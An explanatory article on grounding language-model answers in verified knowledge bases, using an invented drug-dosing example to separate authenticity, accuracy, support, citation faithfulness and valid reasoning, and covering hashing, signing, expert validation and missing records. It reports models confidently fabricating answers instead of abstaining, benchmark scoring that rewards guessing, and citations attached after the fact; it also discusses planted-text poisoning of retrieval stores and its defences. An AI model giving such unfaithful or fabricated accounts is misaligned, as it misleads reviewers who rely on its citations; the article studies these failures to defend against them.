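# Grounding generative model answers in verified knowledge bases and checkable outputs

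## What grounding is and what a check can establish

Grounding makes a generative model's answer depend on identified records or passages, and not on the model's memory alone. A pharmacist who asks a grounded system for a dose receives the dose along with the entries behind it, and can read them. The passages may come from the open web or from a store of statements that people have examined in advance. Using such a store is more ambitious, because a reviewer can then trace a claim back to something that somebody approved, although it is not obvious what this tells the reviewer about the claim. This approach appeals most in medicine, official statistics and law, where a person has to answer for what the machine wrote.

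### How a language model comes to state falsehoods

A language model is a program that has learned, from a huge body of text, to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given everything written so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

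p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". This procedure doesn't look up facts. "The maximum daily dose is 40 mg" and "the maximum daily dose is 60 mg" are equally good English, and the model can assign a higher probability to the true one only if it happened to learn the difference from its training text.

Researchers call a plausible, fluent falsehood of this kind a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, and none said it did not know.

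Such errors would arise even if the training text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks: writing statements, and sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. A model's rate of error in writing is at least roughly twice its rate of error in sorting, on a half-and-half mix of valid statements and random errors. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, so a model sorts them easily and seldom gets them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern. For arbitrary facts like these, the share of false statements after the first stage of training should be at least about the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some corrections:

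error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that occur once, m is the number of wrong answers available (364 for a birthday), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in its training text. With s at 20% and N at 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves 18% if δ is negligible.

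Later stages of training remove many of these errors. Kalai and colleagues think they would remove more if developers scored their models differently. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that declines to answer when unsure. The team showed this effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, by having each model answer twice and withholding the answer when the two responses disagreed. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this safeguard cut errors but also lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under a rule that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

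*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result, a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input. Whether this makes falsehoods inevitable depends on whether a refusal counts as a failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors, though such a model would not be useful.

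The strongest models of late 2026 still guess. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed a test that gives models hard factual questions without a search tool or documents, and instructs them that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. The rate leaves out correct answers, so the share of all questions answered wrongly is lower. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of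 the questions correctly and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67, so it answers about 12% wrongly.

The idea that models invent facts that appear only once in their training data does not explain invented book and article titles very well. Publications are mentioned in many places, yet models have been notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores such facts less reliably than a database of titles drawn from the same training text. The obvious remedy is to let the model consult the database.

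### From the question to the reviewer

A knowledge base is an organised store of statements that a system may consult when it answers. Each entry, called a record, can be a cell in a statistical table, a rule in a clinical guideline, or a triple. A triple has the form subject, relation, object, as in "drug D, maximum daily dose, 40 mg". Two triples connect when they share a subject or an object, and many linked triples make a knowledge graph.

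Consider an invented knowledge base with three records:

- Record 1: The maximum daily dose of drug D is 40 mg.
- Record 2: Halve this dose when the patient's kidney filtration rate is below 30.
- Record 3: Do not give drug D together with drug E.

The filtration rate measures how fast the kidneys clean the blood. A patient has a rate of 25 and already takes drug E. The doctor asks a grounded system for this patient's maximum daily dose of drug D.

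The first step is retrieval, the search for relevant records. *Explaining grounding* (Rijo, 2026) traces the usual design to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and eleven co-authors, who connected a language model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and called the result retrieval-augmented generation. In Google's current version, the model decides whether a search would improve the answer, then writes and runs the queries. An earlier version scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how much it would benefit from fresh web data, and compared the score with a threshold, which developers could change from its default of 0.3. A question about the price of a cryptocurrency scored high, while one about the chemical formula of water scored low. Grounding can therefore fail at the start if the system treats a dosing question as common knowledge and doesn't search the knowledge base. Suppose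 that here it does search, and finds all three records.

Next, the software adds the text of the records to the model's input, along with the doctor's question, which is all that "reading" the records means. The model then produces its answer token by token, as usual, but the records change the probabilities. With record 1 in the input, "40 mg" becomes a far more likely continuation than "60 mg". The model still draws on what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues accept that retrieval reduces hallucination, as several studies have found, but note that the usual scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing useful.

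The intermediate steps are anything the model selects, infers or calculates to get from the records to the answer. Here it has to compare 25 with 30, conclude that record 2 applies, halve 40, and decide whether any other record matters. If it gets the first three steps right but overlooks record 3, it answers "20 mg" and cites records 1 and 2.

None of the records contains the number 20. The doctor reviewing the answer sees a short text with two citations. What else a reviewer can see depends on the product. According to Rijo, Google's service marks exactly which part of the answer goes with each source, while Microsoft's shows developers and users only the citations and a link to the search query, not the raw text that the model received. The doctor opens both records, finds that they match what the answer implies, confirms that half of 40 is 20, and approves a drug that the patient must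 not have. The answer would look exactly the same if the search had never found record 3.

### Five questions about one answer

Checking an answer can mean at least five different things, and the doctor did only some of them. A hypothetical second patient helps distinguish the five. This patient also has a filtration rate of 25 but does not take drug E, and for them 20 mg is correct.

A record is authentic if its stated issuer really issued it and its content hasn't changed since. A digital signature can establish this. Suppose a clerk types the records from memory into a file, puts the hospital's name at the top, and happens to get every number right. The model reads the file and reasons correctly from it to 20 mg. The file is still not authentic, because the hospital didn't issue it, and a reviewer who trusted the letterhead got accurate records only by luck.

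The record is accurate if 40 mg really is the most of drug D that a person should take in a day. Suppose the hospital issues record 1 with a misprint, 80 mg instead of 40. The record is still authentic, because it came from the hospital, but it is wrong. The model halves 80, answers "40 mg" and cites its sources faithfully, but 40 mg is twice the safe dose for this patient.

A third check is whether the cited source supports the claim, meaning that the source, if accurate, is enough to establish it. A claim can be true without being supported. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date may well be right, but the source given to the model does not mention it. In the case of drug D, suppose the model correctly works out 20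 mg from records 1 and 2 but cites only record 1. That record is authentic and accurate, and the model relied on it, but the figure in it is 40, so it does not support the answer on its own.

Another question is whether the record influenced the answer, which research papers call citation faithfulness. A model may have seen drug D in its training text, produce "20 mg" from memory, and then attach records 1 and 2 with a correct calculation. The written answer contains no errors. But if the hospital lowers record 1 to 30 mg, this model will still answer 20 mg, whereas a model that uses the record will answer 15 mg.

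Accurate records can still lead to a wrong answer if the steps from the records to the answer are invalid. For the first patient, who takes drug E, records 1 and 2 are authentic and accurate. The model used both, and they support its answer of 20 mg, but that answer is dangerous because the model dropped record 3. Having the right material does not guarantee that a model will handle it correctly, even when the task is trivial. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it replied 2 or 3. The question contains everything needed to answer it, so a search would not have helped. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

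In each of the five cases, the answer to one question is no and the answer to the other four is yes, so a yes to any four doesn't guarantee a yes to the fifth. The one qualification is that if every step is valid and the records are the only input, all the records behind the answer, taken together, must support it. But the reviewer opens the records the model chose to cite, and those may not be enough to support the answer even if every step is valid.

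The fifth question is also the hardest to settle from the answer alone. Dosing rules have exceptions, so "20 mg" follows from records 1 and 2 but no longer follows once record 3 is added. Whoever checks the steps therefore has to know about records that the answer doesn't mention. This problem doesn't arise in arithmetic or geometry, where a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already follows from the old ones.

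## What freezing, validating and signing each guarantee

The owner of a knowledge base can do part of the reviewer's work in advance by freezing the records, having people validate them, and signing them. A careful hospital would do all three with its records on drug D, but the records could still be wrong. Only validation checks a record against the facts, and its results depend on who does it and what they look for.

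### Freezing

Freezing a knowledge base keeps an identified version of it unchanged, so that everyone who checks an answer consults the same content. The simplest identifier is a version number, but it is reliable only if people change it whenever they change the content. A clerk could correct a dose and leave "version 3" at the top of the file.

A content hash doesn't have this weakness, because software calculates it from the file itself. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same bytes always give the same digest, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) prints the digests of its two figure files, one of which begins with 6601adf7. A reader who has copies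 under other file names can recompute the digests and confirm that the figures are identical. A hash covers only what is in the file, so, as the paper acknowledges, its seals can't prove that a dishonest experimenter made no undisclosed requests to the model.

A hash also depends on the bytes of a text, not its meaning. "40 mg" and "40mg" are the same dose but have different digests, so everyone has to agree on the exact format.

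Freezing keeps the records the same, but the answer may still change, because a model picks its words partly by chance and its vendor may replace it with a newer one. Le Ray (2025), in *Policy-Governed RAG*, therefore proposes fixing the model and the rules for using it along with the documents, so that an auditor can replay a decision. Freezing is mainly useful for reviewing past decisions. *Knowledge Cards* (2026), a proposal for recording expert knowledge in a form that AI systems can use, points out that an organisation can then explain last year's decision by what it knew last year.

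The drawback is that knowledge changes. Suppose the hospital lowers record 1 from 40 mg to 30 mg in March, but the system still uses the February version. For a patient with weak kidneys, it answers 20 mg when the right answer is now 15 mg. The hash still matches because the content is what the hospital approved in February. But an auditor reviewing a February prescription needs the old record. An answer therefore needs to include the version it used and the date that version took effect.

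This problem comes up often in cancer medicine. According to *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela and colleagues, 2025), the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres, maintains nearly 90 guidelines and issued more than 200 updates to them in a single year, or about four a week. Switching automatically to the newest version isn't always right either, because hospitals adopt changes at different times, after training their staff.

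### Validating

Somebody has to approve each update, and "expert-validated" can mean very different amounts of work. In a case study for *SSKG Hub* (2026), a platform that turns sustainability standards into knowledge graphs, a language model drafted 73 triples. Reviewers could keep, revise or delete each one, and a senior expert then reconciled their judgments and certified the result. The platform logged every action with a name and a time. *Knowledge Cards* requires a qualified expert to approve a whole card, which must state the conditions under which its reasoning stops applying. For drug D, an expert who looks at one record at a time would approve record 1 because it correctly states the maximum dose, while an expert who has to state the record's limits would have to mention weak kidneys and drug E.

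Approval can also come from a test. *PRIME* (2026) tested candidate programs for deciding whether a clinical trial broke a US rule on publishing results, and compared their verdicts on 600 registered trials with those of a tracker. The best first attempt agreed with the tracker on 42% of the trials. After one round of repairs agreement rose to 71%, and *PRIME* froze and hashed that version. The hash guarantees that everyone has the same program, but the program leaves out several conditions of the regulation, including the exemption for phase 1 trials, so it can report a trial as overdue that never had to publish.

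The system that Al-Dajani and colleagues built, mostly at the company Color Health, shows validation in more detail. They call it a Large Language Expert, and it works out which tests a newly diagnosed cancer patient still needs before treatment. The process starts from one version of a guideline. OpenAI's model o1 extracts the possible recommendations, the facts about a patient that decide between them, and a rule in formal logic for each recommendation. One of the paper's examples amounts to this rule:

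breast cancer AND younger than 65 → offer a multigene panel test

Experts review and correct the rules. Contradictions and gaps are easier to find in logical form than in prose. The team then saves the approved rules as a versioned snapshot. When the guideline changes, experts edit only the affected rules. A hospital can also give its own approved rules priority over the national ones.

For each patient, a language model reads the health record and answers questions such as "Is the patient younger than 65 years old?" with yes, no or unknown, citing the sentences it relied on. A clinician corrects these answers. Ordinary software then applies the rules, so the same answers always produce the same recommendations.

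The University of California, San Francisco supplied 50 breast cancer cases and 50 colon cancer cases. The system processed each case twice, once with records up to diagnosis and once with records up to treatment. One physician, a Color employee, reviewed the system's output and changed 260 of its 12,532 answers (2.1%) and 135 of the 2,971 items in its test plans (4.5%). These rates are low, but they include only what the physician chose to change, so any error the physician overlooked counts as a success.

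The team judged that 1.3% of the answers were real errors by the system. It attributed 40% of those errors to wrong inferences, 37% to date calculations and 23% to the knowledge base, where some questions were ambiguous. In one case the model answered that a patient was over 65, when the patient was 56 at diagnosis. With that answer, the rule above would not recommend the genetic test, even though experts had approved the rule and the software had applied it correctly.

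An approved rule can also be right in general but wrong for a particular patient. In one case, the system recommended a scan because the patient's kidney failure and enlarged heart looked like signs that the cancer had spread. The physician removed the scan because cancer had caused neither condition. Clinical judgment that departed from the guidelines accounted for 39% of the corrections to the test plans, and Al-Dajani and colleagues expect that there will always be some corrections of this kind.

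### Signing

A log entry with an expert's name is useful only if nobody can forge it or change the record afterwards. A digital signature protects against both. The hospital creates a pair of mathematically linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the public key can check one.

RSA, a common signature scheme, also works with small numbers, such as a private key of 7 and a public key of (3, 33).

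1. The hospital hashes record 1, "The maximum daily dose of drug D is 40 mg." A toy hash function gives the number 4.
2. The hospital raises 4 to the power of its private key, which gives 4⁷ = 16,384. It divides this by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature, and the hospital sends it out with the record.
3. The doctor's software hashes the record it has received and also gets 4.
4. It then raises the signature to the power of 3, from the public key, which gives 16³ = 4,096. The remainder after dividing by 33 is 4. The two numbers match, so the software accepts the record.

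If somebody changes 40 mg to 80 mg along the way, the record will have a different hash, say 9. The signature still yields 4, so the check fails. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the private key. Real keys replace 33 with a number hundreds of digits long, and their security depends on how hard it is to find that number's prime factors.

The hospital could sign every record separately, but it may prefer to sign the whole knowledge base at once. A single hash of the entire file would force the doctor to download everything in order to check one dose. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing the records in pairs. With a fourth record added to make the numbers even, and H standing for the hash function, the hospital calculates:

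- a = H(record 1), b = H(record 2), c = H(record 3), d = H(record 4)
- e = H(a followed by b), f = H(c followed by d)
- root = H(e followed by f)

The hospital signs only the root. To show that record 1 belongs to the signed collection, the system sends the doctor record 1, the hashes b and f, and the signed root. The doctor's software computes a from the record, e from a and b, and the root from e and f, then compares the result with the signed root. This method, called a Merkle inclusion proof, needs only about 20 hashes for a collection of a million records, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

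An inclusion proof covers only the records that arrive. The doctor whose patient takes drug E can receive valid proofs for records 1 and 2 without learning about record 3. A variant called a sparse Merkle tree can also prove that a collection has no record under a given label, but the doctor has to know which label to ask about. *TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes VeriRAG, a system that goes further by proving that a service returned the documents its search procedure selects from a fixed collection. For a collection of 37 gigabytes, producing the proof took 96 seconds and checking it took three. However, if the search procedure ranks record 3 too low, the proof will be valid even though the record is missing.

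A signed record that contains a misprint still passes the signature check. The signature does show that the hospital is responsible for the mistake, because the hospital can't plausibly claim that someone altered the record later. Issuing a corrected record isn't enough, because the old one still matches its signature. The hospital also has to give its records expiry dates or publish a list of withdrawn versions that the doctor's software checks.

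A stolen private key is worse, because the thief can sign any dose in the hospital's name and every check will succeed. Le Ray's design names the key in each signed document and keeps a registry of keys that are no longer valid. Revoking a key stops new forgeries, but it also casts doubt on everything the hospital signed before the theft, because a thief can put an old date on a new record. An independent timestamp would distinguish genuine records from backdated forgeries. Similarly, *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* uses two independent kinds of attestation for each sealed file because they fail in different ways.

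The public key needs protection as well. If the doctor's software accepts a forger's key as the hospital's, it will verify the forger's signatures as genuine.

### When the approver has other aims

People may also approve a record for reasons other than its accuracy. Ruwiki, a Russian online encyclopedia, opened in June 2023 with articles it had copied from Russian Wikipedia. It has grown to 13 million users, according to Kommersant's interview with its founder, Vladimir Medeyko, *Вопрос достоверности данных становится критическим* (2026) ("The question of data reliability is becoming critical").

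Recent English-language articles present Ruwiki's AI assistant as a model of grounding. Scott (2026) writes in *Who Gets Credit for the Knowledge in AI Responses* that the assistant bases its answers entirely on verified encyclopedia articles, and that editors decide what goes into those articles and link every claim to sources. According to its subtitle, IBTimes UK's *The Blue Footnote Illusion* (2026), which the site labels "Contributor Content", explains how Ruwiki makes AI responses verifiable. Neither article reports any accuracy measurements.

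*Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych, Kosovan and colleagues, 2025) compares about 1.9 million Ruwiki articles with their Russian Wikipedia originals, using data from May to September 2023. It describes Ruwiki as an effort to make the content conform to Russian law. Ruwiki's editors had changed only 1.75% of the articles, but these drew about 14.2% of Russian Wikipedia's page views, and those with changes to the text itself drew about 9.6%. Among articles linked to both Ukraine and Russia, the editors had changed 77.5%.

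Some changes were routine updates to labels and categories, but about 44% concerned territory, sanctions and the terminology of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Editors replaced "Donetsk Oblast" with "Donetsk People's Republic" and removed words such as "invasion" and "war". The sources they added most often belonged to the Russian government or the administrations of occupied territories, while many of those they deleted were Ukrainian government websites. The study left out articles that Ruwiki wrote from scratch and didn't test the AI assistant.

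An assistant's faithful summary of one of these altered articles would still pass most of a reviewer's checks. The summary would match the article, the article would match its footnote, and named editors would have approved the article. If Ruwiki signed its articles, the signatures would be valid too. These checks would correctly establish that Ruwiki's editors stand behind the text, but the reader would learn nothing about the sources those editors removed.

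This problem also occurs outside government. A hospital's list of recommended drugs may reflect prices as well as effectiveness. A reviewer who wants to rely on an approval therefore needs to know what the approver was asked to judge.

### Signing in practice

Large vendors have hardly begun to sign the collections that their models search. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, surveyed the documentation of Amazon's AWS Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI in September, using copies saved on 22 May. All four offer retrieval with citations, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the documents. The model writes the citations itself, and they wouldn't reveal tampering. The survey covers what vendors offer, so some customers could still be signing their own records before uploading them.

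Anthropic and Google do sign the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. When a developer's software sends this reasoning back in a later request, the vendor can check that it came from the model. Ansari notes that outsiders can't use these signatures to verify where reasoning came from. The signatures also don't show whether a dosing record is genuine.

Le Ray's proposal would give the reviewer a signed receipt with every important answer. The system searches only approved documents and rejects any that apply to the wrong country or period. It abstains unless it finds at least two independent sources that support the answer, finds none that contradicts it, and estimates that the risk of error is low enough. The receipt lists the smallest set of evidence that passes these checks, the results of the checks, and what would have changed the decision. It also includes Merkle proofs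 for the cited passages, so that an auditor can verify them offline.

Le Ray's targets for the design are to cut confident errors by at least 20%, to answer within 0.9 seconds in 95% of cases, and to cost at most 2.2 times as much to run as an ordinary system. Le Ray measured none of these, reports no users or deployments, and describes the whole design as a thought experiment. A receipt would be evidence of what the system checked, but Le Ray does not promise that the sources are true.

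TrustRAG, the system by Liu and colleagues, exists as a prototype. Experts score each document before anyone uses it, and cryptography hides the individual scores so that nobody can bribe or punish an expert for a vote. Each expert supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the vote comes from a registered expert and lies within the allowed range without revealing the vote. A committee of computers then adds up the scores without any of them seeing a single one. A document's credibility is

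w = S / (n × S_max)

where S is the total score, n the number of experts, and S_max the highest score an expert can give. If five experts can give up to 10 points each and their scores add up to 40, the credibility is 0.8. The system ranks documents by a weighted sum of relevance and credibility, and hashes tie the scores and the ranking to the answer, so that a user can recalculate the ranking.

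The ranking depends heavily on the choice of weights. With equal weights, a document with a relevance of 0.6 and a credibility of 0.9 scores 0.75, while one with a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.5 scores 0.70. A relevant but obscure warning about a drug interaction could therefore rank below a well-regarded general guideline.

Liu and colleagues measured the system's speed and resistance to tampering. On a laptop, proving that a vote was valid took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds with the faster of two proof methods, and tallying 100 votes took 1.1 seconds. When they removed the component that checks the total against the hidden votes, the system could no longer detect a falsified total. Removing the committee's authorisation cut the tallying time to 2.4 milliseconds but left the system unable to detect an unauthorised result. They did not test whether the answers became more accurate, and they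 state that a high score reflects the experts' endorsement, not the truth.

### Is signing worth its cost?

The case for signing has four premises:

1. Records can change, by accident or through an attack, between the people who approved them and the model.
2. A reviewer who reads the answer and its citations won't notice.
3. Checking a signature would reveal the change.
4. The harm this prevents is greater than the cost of signing.

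The first premise is plausible wherever many people can add documents. In a test on UK building regulations, a list of approved documents and their hashes protected against planted text, with no measurable loss of accuracy in the configuration used (He, 2026, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*). This is evidence for hashed lists, not for signatures, which a hospital may not need if it runs its own system and keeps its own list safe. Signatures become more useful when records pass through several organisations, because the doctor's software can check the issuer's approval without trusting everyone in between.

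The second premise is hard to dispute, since a wrong dose looks exactly like a correct one. The third premise holds for changes made after signing if the private key is safe and the software rejects records that fail the check.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth. The TrustRAG prototype suggests that the calculations take little computing power, but somebody also has to guard the keys, withdraw old versions and sign every update. Le Ray guesses that the effort makes sense where a wrong answer costs more than €10,000, but nobody has measured this.

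The main objection is that most errors arise after the model has read the record. In the Color study, 77% of the system's real errors in answering questions about patients were wrong inferences or date calculations, and the other 23% came from ambiguities in the knowledge base. A signature would have prevented none of these errors. Better validation might have prevented more than the 23% caused by ambiguities. For example, the model wrongly assumed that a patient over 50 was past menopause, and the team plans to fix this by adding a rule for menopausal status to the knowledge base.

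The objection is strong, but the Color study can't show that altered records are rare, because it used a controlled set of rules that nobody was trying to attack. Altered records can also do more damage per error, since a false maximum dose can affect everyone who takes the drug until somebody notices, while a mistake about one patient's age affects only that patient. Signing therefore makes sense for records that several organisations share. A hospital that controls its own knowledge base and has money for only one improvement would probably do better to have ordinary code calculate the dates.

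## What to conclude when records are silent or disagree

Signing and validating help only with records that exist. Suppose the doctor's next patient takes drug F, and no hospital record mentions drugs D and F together. Whether the system may call the combination safe depends on what a missing record means.

### Closed and open worlds

Under the closed-world assumption, any statement missing from the knowledge base is false. If a hospital's knowledge base has no record of an interaction between drugs D and F, the system infers that there is none and approves the combination. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, so the system answers that whether they interact is unknown.

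The closed reading suits a staff list or a sports league's register, because nobody becomes an employee or a player without an entry. It fails elsewhere, as in an example from *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023), where a knowledge base lists Marie Curie as a citizen of Poland but omits her Russian and French citizenships. Under the closed reading, we would wrongly conclude that she was not a French citizen. Under the open reading, we would not know whether she was French, but we would not know whether she was Australian either. Most large knowledge bases hold only positive statements, so under the open reading they can never yield a "no".

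The usual compromise is to close only part of the knowledge base. An expert adds a statement that the records of one kind are complete, for example that the list of drugs that interact with D has no gaps. Formally, this means

σ(K) = σ(K*)

where σ is a query, such as "everything that interacts with D", K is the actual knowledge base, and K* is an imaginary one that contains every true statement on the subject. If the expert is right and F isn't on the list, the system can answer that D and F don't interact. A known total is useful too. If Curie won 37 awards and the knowledge base has two of them, it holds about 5% of the full list, and nobody should read anything into a missing award. Experts can also enter negative statements directly, such as "D does not interact with F", although there are far too many true negatives to enter them all.

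Drug databases have large gaps. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) looked up 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates in Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com. Together the databases listed 1,143 interacting pairs, of which only 9.4% appeared in all three and 69.9% appeared in just one. Micromedex listed 414, so a hospital that used it alone under the closed reading would treat the other 729 pairs as safe. Some of these gaps may be deliberate, because publishers differ in what they consider clinically important.

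The records are worse for herbal medicines. Phan, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, checked what patients at two Vietnamese hospitals were taking against four databases. Of the 120 pairs flagged as interacting, 104 appeared in only one database, and several plants that patients commonly used appeared in none. Treating a missing record as proof of no interaction would imply that those plants are safe with every drug.

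It isn't much more reassuring when two databases both lack a record either. *Categorical Analysis of Database Consistency in Reporting Drug–Drug Interactions for Cardiovascular Diseases* (2024) compares Drugs.com with WebMD on 19,652 drug pairs and finds the same rating for 77.2% of them. But in 90.6% of those matches, neither database listed an interaction. Among the roughly 5,900 pairs that at least one listed, the severity ratings matched for only 24%.

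The databases omit some interactions and disagree about others. Of the 107 drug pairs listed in all three databases that Shareef and colleagues examined, only 39 had the same severity rating in each. Micromedex rates the interaction between the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac as major, Drugs.com as moderate and Lexicomp as minor. A checker that can only answer "true" or "false" has to guess in such cases, so it needs a third verdict, "undecided", in addition to "verified" and "falsified".

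### A checker with three verdicts

Farrugia and Dingli (2026), in *A Trust-Centric Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Verifiable Large Language Model Claims*, describe a system that gives these verdicts on medical claims. It translates a claim into logic, searches a signed knowledge graph for triples that support or contradict it, and gives each triple a weight between 0 and 1:

w = α₁·sig + α₂·rep + α₃·fresh + α₄·comp + α₅·corr

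The five signals are:

- sig: 1 if the triple has a valid digital signature, otherwise 0
- rep: the reputation of the source, from 0 to 1
- fresh: how recent the triple is, starting near 1 and decaying with age
- comp: the share of the fields about the triple's origin that someone has filled in
- corr: the share of independent sources that confirm the triple

The coefficients α₁ to α₅ add up to 1, and each is 0.2 by default. An unsigned triple can still earn a high weight from the other four signals. For settings where a signature is mandatory, Farrugia and Dingli offer a signature-gated variant:

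w = sig × (α₂·rep + α₃·fresh + α₄·comp + α₅·corr) / (1 − α₁)

Here an unsigned triple always has a weight of 0.

The verdict depends on two numbers. W⁺ is the highest weight of any supporting triple, and W⁻ is the highest weight of any contradicting one. Either is 0 if there are no such triples. With the default thresholds, a claim is

- verified if W⁺ > 0.5 and W⁺ − W⁻ > 0.3
- falsified if W⁻ > 0.5 and W⁻ − W⁺ > 0.3
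- undecided otherwise.

The first threshold demands a good enough source, and the second demands a clear lead over the other side. For the claim "Aspirin is a nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug", the system found three supporting triples:

| Signal | World Health Organization (WHO) | DrugBank | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| sig | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rep | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| fresh | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
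| comp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| corr | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Weight | 0.765 | 0.711 | 0.402 |

The signals printed for DrugBank actually give 0.728, but this doesn't affect the result. W⁺ is 0.765, nothing contradicts the claim, and the verdict is "verified".

The claim that such anti-inflammatory drugs are safe for patients with chronic kidney disease fails because a signed triple from the European Medicines Agency contradicts it with a weight of 0.739, while an unsigned health blog supports it with only 0.244. In a third, invented example, a British guideline supports a claim about a drug combination with a weight of 0.914, and a European safety bulletin contradicts it with 0.890. This claim remains undecided because both sources are trustworthy and the lead is only 0.024.

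Farrugia and Dingli ran the system on 50 claims with a graph of 98 triples. It verified 30 claims, falsified one and left 19 undecided. These figures don't show how accurate the system is, because nobody compared its verdicts with independent ones. Farrugia and Dingli also chose and annotated the claims themselves, and they translated the claims into logic by hand because their automatic translator had done poorly on drug interactions. The claims came from established pharmacology, so most were presumably true, which makes the run a weak test of whether the system catches false ones.

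In an open review for the journal, Antonia Wüst raises most of these problems and recommends major revisions. Wüst also asks whether organisations such as WHO issued the signatures or Farrugia and Dingli simulated them for the experiment.

The system verified all 16 claims that state simple facts or plain conjunctions of them. It left all 12 conditional claims undecided, such as "patients with renal failure should not receive nephrotoxic drugs", because the graph has no triples about groups of patients. Record 2, which halves the dose of drug D for patients with weak kidneys, is also a conditional rule. The system was therefore least helpful with the kind of claim the doctor's decision depends on.

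### Where the verdict rule fails

Several weaknesses of the rule can be seen from its arithmetic alone. With equal coefficients, an unsigned triple that is perfect on the other four signals has a weight of 0.8, so it passes the 0.5 threshold and outranks WHO's signed triple on aspirin. The gated variant fixes this, but it also ignores every reliable source that doesn't sign its data.

Unsigned triples can also prevent a verdict. Suppose a Wikidata entry with the scores in the table contradicted WHO on aspirin. WHO would lead by 0.363, and the claim would still be verified. But if the contributor simply filled in the missing fields about the entry's origin, its weight would rise to 0.482, WHO's lead would shrink to 0.283, and the claim would be undecided.

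Taking the maximum causes a different problem, because a single false record from a trusted signer can verify a claim that nothing contradicts. Farrugia and Dingli chose the maximum so that one authoritative guideline can establish a fact, and so that an attacker can't win by adding hundreds of weak triples. A thousand blogs with a weight of 0.244 each still count as 0.244 together. But if the hospital misprints record 1 as 80 mg, and the record scores as well as WHO's record on aspirin, the system will verify the double dose. It will also report a confidence of 1.00, because it calculates confidence as W⁺/(W⁺ + W⁻), which is always 1 when W⁻ is 0.

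The system leaves a claim undecided when no record supports it. But when no record contradicts a claim, the system sets W⁻ to 0, just as it would if experts had looked for objections and found none. This is close to a closed-world assumption about objections, which a knowledge base with gaps doesn't justify.

Farrugia and Dingli argue that a planted triple would need confirmation from another trusted source before it could materially affect a verdict, but their formula doesn't require this. The European Medicines Agency's triple decided the only "falsified" verdict in the test with a corroboration score of 0.00. Raising the corroboration coefficient to 0.5 would make confirmation necessary, since an unconfirmed triple could then never exceed the threshold. But the graph is too small for sources to confirm one another, so with the other four coefficients at 0.125 each, WHO's triple on aspirin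 would score 0.485 and a textbook fact would become undecided.

Updates also cause problems. Suppose the hospital lowers record 1 from 40 mg to 30 mg and leaves the old version in the graph. If the two records differ only in freshness, their weights differ by at most 0.2. The rule requires a lead of more than 0.3, so it can't select either dose. Weighting records therefore doesn't remove the need to withdraw outdated ones.

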